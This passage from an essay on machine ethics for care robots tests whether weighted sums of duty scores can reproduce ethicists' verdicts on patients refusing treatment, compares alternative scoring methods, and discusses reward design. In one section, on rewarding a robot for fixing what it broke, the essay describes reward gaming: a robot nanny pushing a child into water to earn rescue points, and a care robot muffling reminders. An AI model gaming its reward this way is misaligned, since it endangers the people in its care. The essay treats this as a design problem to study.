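When the scores are close, the robot can't easily ask a care worker what to do, because asking "Should I report that she missed her dose?" already tells the worker that she missed it. The staff therefore have to agree with the resident beforehand on what the robot should do in such cases. Akay and colleagues have a commander make the final choice from a few leading options, but that works only when showing the options doesn't carry one of them out.

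If nobody can answer in time, the robot could choose the action whose largest loss over the plausible weights is smallest. When the score counts only the resident and $x$ is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, that action is Remind, which loses at most 0.85. When the daughter's weight is 0.2, it is Report, which loses at most 0.64, compared with 1.36 for Remind. So this rule doesn't always favour the mildest action, and someone still has to decide which weights are plausible.

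Whether the robot can change course later may matter more. After a reminder it can still report the resident, but it can't take back a report. For a painkiller, that is a good reason to remind her first when the scores are close. For insulin, waiting could do serious harm, so the robot should have a time limit after which it calls someone.

A robot near a switching point may also treat the same event differently on different days. If small changes in its estimates move Report from just ahead of Remind to just behind, the robot might report the resident for missing a tablet on Monday but remind them when they miss the same tablet on Tuesday. The designer could have the robot keep its previous choice until another action leads by a set margin, such as half a point, and tell the resident when its policy changes.

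## Can any weights reproduce expert moral judgement?

A care home that compares sets of weights assumes that at least one of them would make its robot act rightly. Researchers can test this assumption by collecting cases in which ethicists agree on the right action and looking for weights that select that action in every case. *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) describes a program that allows such a test. The program decides whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change his mind.

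### Six patients who refuse treatment

The program scores each action from −1 to 1 on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy ($A$), preventing harm, or non-maleficence ($N$), and doing good, or beneficence ($B$). It then adds the scores:

$$M(a) = 1 \times A(a) + 0.74\,N(a) + 0.52\,B(a)$$

Pontier and Hoorn ordered these weights to match a consensus in medical ethics that autonomy matters most and that harm matters more than a missed benefit. The six cases and their verdicts come from Buchanan and Brock. Accepting a refusal scores 1 for autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and 0.5 if it isn't, while trying again always scores −0.5. The two actions have opposite scores on the other two duties. The totals below are calculated from the printed weights.

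| Case | Accept: $A$, $N$, $B$ | Total for Accept | Total for Try again | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic out of irrational fear | 0.5, −1, −1 | −0.76 | **0.76** | Try again |
| 2. Refuses the same antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | 1, −1, −1 | −0.26 | **0.76** | Accept |
| 3. Same beliefs, but the antibiotic would prevent only mild complications | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | **0.37** | 0.13 | Accept |
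| 4. Believes false rumours about a medicine that would only ease symptoms | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | **0.24** | −0.24 | Accept |
| 5. Has incurable cancer, denies it, and refuses a few more months of life | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.13 | **0.13** | Try again |
| 6. Is depressed and refuses safe surgery that could transform his life | 0.5, 0, −1 | −0.02 | **0.02** | Try again |

The sum matches the ethicists' verdict in every case except the second, where the highest-scoring action is for the health worker to keep pressing a man who has made an informed decision. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives 2 extra points to any action with the maximum autonomy score. This raises the score of Accept to 1.74 in case 2, and the program then matches all six verdicts.

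Case 6 is very close. Pontier and Hoorn report totals of 0.04 and −0.04, but their weights give 0.02 and −0.02. Both pairs give the same verdict, but it would change if the weight on beneficence fell from 0.52 to below 0.5.

### Why different weights don't help

Better weights could not have made the extra rule unnecessary. Pontier and Hoorn don't prove this, but two of their cases are enough to do so. Keep the weight on autonomy at 1, and let $n$ and $b$ be the weights on non-maleficence and beneficence. In case 5, the program tries again only if

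$$-0.5 + 0.5n + 0.5b > 0.5 - 0.5n - 0.5b, \quad \text{so} \quad n + b > 1$$

In case 2, it accepts the refusal only if

$$1 - n - b > -0.5 + n + b, \quad \text{so} \quad n + b < 0.75$$

No two numbers add up to more than 1 and less than 0.75. Fixing autonomy's weight at 1 doesn't affect the result, because multiplying all three weights by the same positive number never changes the chosen action. A weight of zero would require $n + b$ to be both above and below zero. A negative weight wouldn't work either, because if $a$ is the weight on autonomy, case 1 requires $n + b$ to be more than $a/2$ and case 2 requires it to be less than $3a/4$, which is possible only if $a$ is positive.

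In case 5, the ethicists override a refusal based on a mistake to give the patient a few more months of life. In case 2, they accept an informed refusal even though the patient will probably die. They therefore give much more weight to a refusal when it is informed, but the program scores full autonomy only twice as high as partial autonomy. If the other scores stay the same, accepting an informed refusal would have to score more than 1.5, which is over three times the 0.5 for an uninformed one. The extra 2 points are enough, because they are equivalent to a score of 3.

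### When one value changes how much another counts

Scoring separately whether the robot follows the patient's wishes and whether the patient is informed would make the problem worse. The patient is equally informed whichever action the health worker chooses, so the score for being informed adds the same amount to both actions' totals and cancels out. The program would then choose the same action in case 1 and case 2, whatever scores and weights the designer gave it.

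The sum fails here because it requires what decision analysts call preferential independence, which means that how someone trades some values against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the remaining values. An analyst could test this by asking a nurse whether she would follow a resident's wishes despite a given danger, then changing only how well informed the resident is and asking again. If her answer changes, the values aren't independent.

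Some sums require assumptions about strength of preference in addition to passing this check. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) notes that some applied papers defend adding by citing preferential independence without mentioning these assumptions. The care robot needs them because it adds the resident's total to her daughter's.

Philosophers have long discussed wholes whose value isn't the sum of the values of their parts. G. E. Moore called them organic unities, and *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are much more useful together than either is alone. Wolfgang Schwarz defends addition, provided the things added matter in themselves. He could reply that following an uninformed wish was never valuable in itself, so the designer listed the wrong item. But replacing it with "following an informed wish" would put the connection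 between the two values into the definition of one of them.

Another repair is to add interaction terms, which multiply pairs of scores:

$$S(a) = \sum_k v_k\,u_k(a) + \sum_{j<k} v_{jk}\,u_j(a)\,u_k(a)$$

Suppose that accepting a refusal is worth 1 point more than trying again if the patient is uninformed, and $1 + q$ points more if he is informed. In cases 1 and 2, the harm and lost benefit favour trying again by 2.52 points, so any $q$ above 1.52 gives the right answer in both. But four values form six pairs, and adding a weight for each pair raises the number of weights from four to ten. An analyst would need at least nine trade-off questions to set them, instead of three.

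Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, use multiplication in a later version of the program. They separate self-determination, or freedom from interference, from the ability to make a meaningful choice, and calculate

$$\text{autonomy} = (\text{information} \times \text{cognitive functioning} \times \text{reflection}) \times \text{self-determination}$$

with every factor between 0 and 1. Self-determination is itself a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity, because losing some privacy still leaves a person partly free. But someone with no information about the consequences has an autonomy of zero, however clearly she thinks. If challenging a refusal costs points in proportion to the patient's autonomy, this can resolve the conflict between cases 2 and 5, as long as the cancer patient's autonomy is less than half the religious patient's.

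Multiplying the factors can make the autonomy score too low, though. A resident who scores 0.8 on all four factors has an autonomy of only 0.41, and each factor a designer adds would lower it further unless the resident scored perfectly on it.

### A rule learned from four cases

Anderson and colleagues had already written that linear weights can't capture how these duties are related. Their scores for the same cases are exactly twice Pontier and Hoorn's, so the proof above applies to those scores too. For their medical adviser, MedEthEx, they used inductive logic programming, in which a computer looks for logical rules that fit every correct example and no incorrect one.

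With three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that is either fully autonomous or not, there are 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, which are cases 2, 4, 5 and 6 in the table. They made four incorrect examples by swapping the actions. The program learned to prefer one action to another if its scores exceed the other's by at least the amounts in any one row:

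| Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| any | any | 3 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | any | −2 |
| any | 3 | −2 |

A negative number means that the preferred action may score lower on that duty by up to that amount. In case 2, accepting scores 3 points higher for autonomy, so the first row applies regardless of the scores on the other duties. For the 18 cases, the four rows amount to the rule that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit.

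In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson believe this principle was implicit in ethicists' judgements but nobody had stated it before. They also used it in EthEl, their medication-reminder system, where notifying a supervisor corresponds to trying again. In the medication example, a robot following the rule would not report a resident who skipped her dose knowingly and freely, but would report her if she misunderstood what the tablet was for and missing it could harm her.

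The learned rule also provides a larger test of Pontier and Hoorn's weights. Their sum agrees with the rule in 14 of the 18 cases without the extra 2 points, and in 17 with them. The exception is a refusal that isn't fully autonomous and would lead to some harm but no lost benefit. Under the rule, the right action is to try again, but the sum is 0.13 for accepting and −0.13 for trying again.

Keeping the extra points but changing the weights to 1.1 for non-maleficence and 0.6 for beneficence gives the right answer in all 18 cases. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce these ethicists' verdicts, but only after someone has used those verdicts to work out how much a fully autonomous refusal should score. Non-maleficence also gets a higher weight than autonomy, even though the ethicists never let the other duties override autonomy when a decision is fully autonomous.

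The sum and the rule also behave differently when the decision affects other people. With Pontier and Hoorn's weights and the extra 2 points, accepting the refusal in case 2 scores 0.98 higher than trying again. If the patient had a wife and the program counted her grief as 1 point in favour of trying again, it would press him to take the antibiotic. The extra 2 points work like a constraint only while the other terms stay small enough.

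The learned rule, however, can rank each of two treatments above the other, which a weighted sum can never do. Suppose that two treatments respect a patient's wishes equally, but one scores 1 point higher for preventing harm and the other scores 3 points higher for improving her life. The first treatment is preferable under the third row of the rule, and the second is preferable under the fourth. This can't happen in the 18 cases, because the recommended treatment never scores lower than accepting the refusal on either duty. Anderson and colleagues expect to revise the rule as new cases reveal its mistakes, so a care home would need to test it on the kinds of decision its own robot faces.

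### Compromises that no weights select

Weighted sums have a second limitation, which is why five of Denver's bullets could not win with any weights. Suppose three actions score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. If the first value has a weight of $v$ and the second has $1 - v$, the totals are $10v$, $10(1 - v)$ and 4. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so the robot never chooses the third action. Yet neither of the other actions is better than (4, 4) on both values, and someone who wants to avoid a complete failure on either value might reasonably prefer the third.

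The same thing could happen to Remind. If it scored 5 instead of 6 on all four of the resident's values, its total for her would be 5 with any weights. The average of Report's and Log's scores is at least 5.5 on each value, so with any weights at least one of them would total 5.5 or more, and the robot would never remind her when the score counted only the resident.

*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains this geometrically. Weighted sums can reach every part of a curve of possible compromises only if the curve has no dents. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this limit to argue against building general AI that maximises a single numerical reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues want a system to receive a separate reward for each objective, which would also let it adapt quickly if its priorities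 changed. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the same problem in methods that train AI models on a weighted sum of rewards.

A utilitarian may not see this as a fault. Tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives an expected score of 5 on each value, which is better than the compromise's 4. If the numbers measure how much each result is worth, including how bad it is to get nothing on one value, there is no reason to choose the compromise. But a nurse's ratings out of 10 may not measure this, and the resident would have to live with one of the two results rather than their average.

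If a complete failure on one value is worse than the ratings imply, the designer can use a curved utility, in which each further point is worth less than the one before. With square roots, the compromise wins whenever $v$ is between 0.37 and 0.63. At equal weights, it scores 2 and the extremes score about 1.58. But the amount of curvature is another choice that affects the result. In the example where Remind scores 5 on everything, Log gets 2.32 and Remind gets 2.24 with square roots and equal weights, so the robot still wouldn't remind the resident.

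A weighted Tchebycheff score compares each action with an ideal one instead. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) includes it among the methods that can reach compromises a weighted sum misses. In a common form, the robot chooses the action that minimises

$$\max_k\; v_k\,\bigl(z_k - u_k(a)\bigr)$$

where $z_k$ is the ideal score on value $k$. With an ideal of 10 on both values and equal weights, each extreme falls short by 10 on one value, while the compromise never falls short by more than 6, so the compromise wins. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three policies, none of which is better than another in every respect. A weighted sum can select only two of them, while a version of the Tchebycheff score can select all three.

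This score has the opposite fault, because it depends only on the largest shortfall. It ranks (4, 4) above (10, 3.9), even though the second option is six points better on one value and only a tenth of a point worse on the other. Non-linear scores can also make robots harder to train. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several in a standard learning algorithm and found all of them unstable. A care robot that only has to compare three listed actions would avoid this problem, because it can calculate each score directly.

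### Rewarding a robot for fixing what it broke

Adding up a robot's scores over time can also go wrong. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that pushes a child into a lake to earn points for the rescue. In their example, a child in the water scores −0.2 and a rescued child scores 0.5, so each push and rescue adds 0.3 to the running total. Similarly, a care robot that earned points whenever a second reminder worked could raise its score by making the first one easy to miss.

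Yun and colleagues try three other ways to combine the scores. The first averages them. The second, which they call blame, adds up only the negative scores after the starting situation and divides by the number of bad situations. The third also reduces the penalty each time a situation recurs.

| What happens | Running total | Average | Blame | Blame, reduced for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baby is in the water and the robot rescues it | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
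| The robot then pushes it in and rescues it again | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| The baby is in the water and the robot goes home | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The average removes the incentive to push the baby in but doesn't discourage pushing. Both blame scores discourage it but give no credit for a rescue. A sequence that ends with the baby still in the water scores 0, the same as one that saves the baby. None of the three methods has all the properties Yun and colleagues want.

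A designer could instead keep the running total and subtract points for any danger the robot causes. With a penalty of 0.4 for pushing the baby in, each push followed by a rescue would lower the total by 0.1, but the rescue itself would still add points. The robot would have to keep a record of the harm it had caused, which is harder to do when the harm comes from an omission, such as a reminder it gave too quietly.

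### Could the ethicists be wrong?

A utilitarian can reply that when the weighted sum conflicts with an expert verdict, the verdict may be wrong. Without case 2, Pontier and Hoorn's weights fit the other five cases and need no extra rule. Abandoning case 5 instead would also remove the contradiction, but non-maleficence would then need a weight below 0.25, because case 6 requires a beneficence weight above 0.5 and case 2 requires the two weights to total less than 0.75. Doing good would count more than twice as much as preventing harm, the reverse of the order that medical ethicists accept. The utilitarian therefore has better reason to question case 2 than case 5.

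Pontier and Hoorn suggest several grounds for doing so. They say that most people outside medicine might want to question a refusal that will lead to death, but offer no survey, and the participants in Soares and colleagues' study found it more acceptable to respect a refusal. Pontier and Hoorn also wonder whether a religious leader has put pressure on the patient. If so, his decision isn't fully autonomous and case 2 becomes much like case 1, where the sum already gives the right answer. But this changes the facts of the case, and doesn't show that the health worker should override a patient who has decided for himself.

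Their most difficult example is euthanasia. A fully autonomous request to die would have the same scores as case 2, so the program would accept it, though many countries forbid active euthanasia. Either those laws are wrong or the two cases differ in some way that the three duties don't capture. When two cases have the same scores but ethicists recommend a different action in each, Anderson and Anderson conclude that the program needs another duty, another feature or a finer scale.

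A utilitarian could also accept the ethicists' verdict in case 2 and argue that the program has left out some consequences. Pontier and Hoorn treat duties as a way of estimating total utility, because calculating every consequence directly would take too long. If doctors kept pressing people who had made informed decisions, for example, some patients might avoid doctors altogether. Trying again leads by 1.02 points in case 2, so the damage would have to exceed that to change the result. Pontier and Hoorn don't estimate the damage, and a designer who picked a larger figure just to match the ethicists would be relying on the ethicists' judgement rather than on a prediction.
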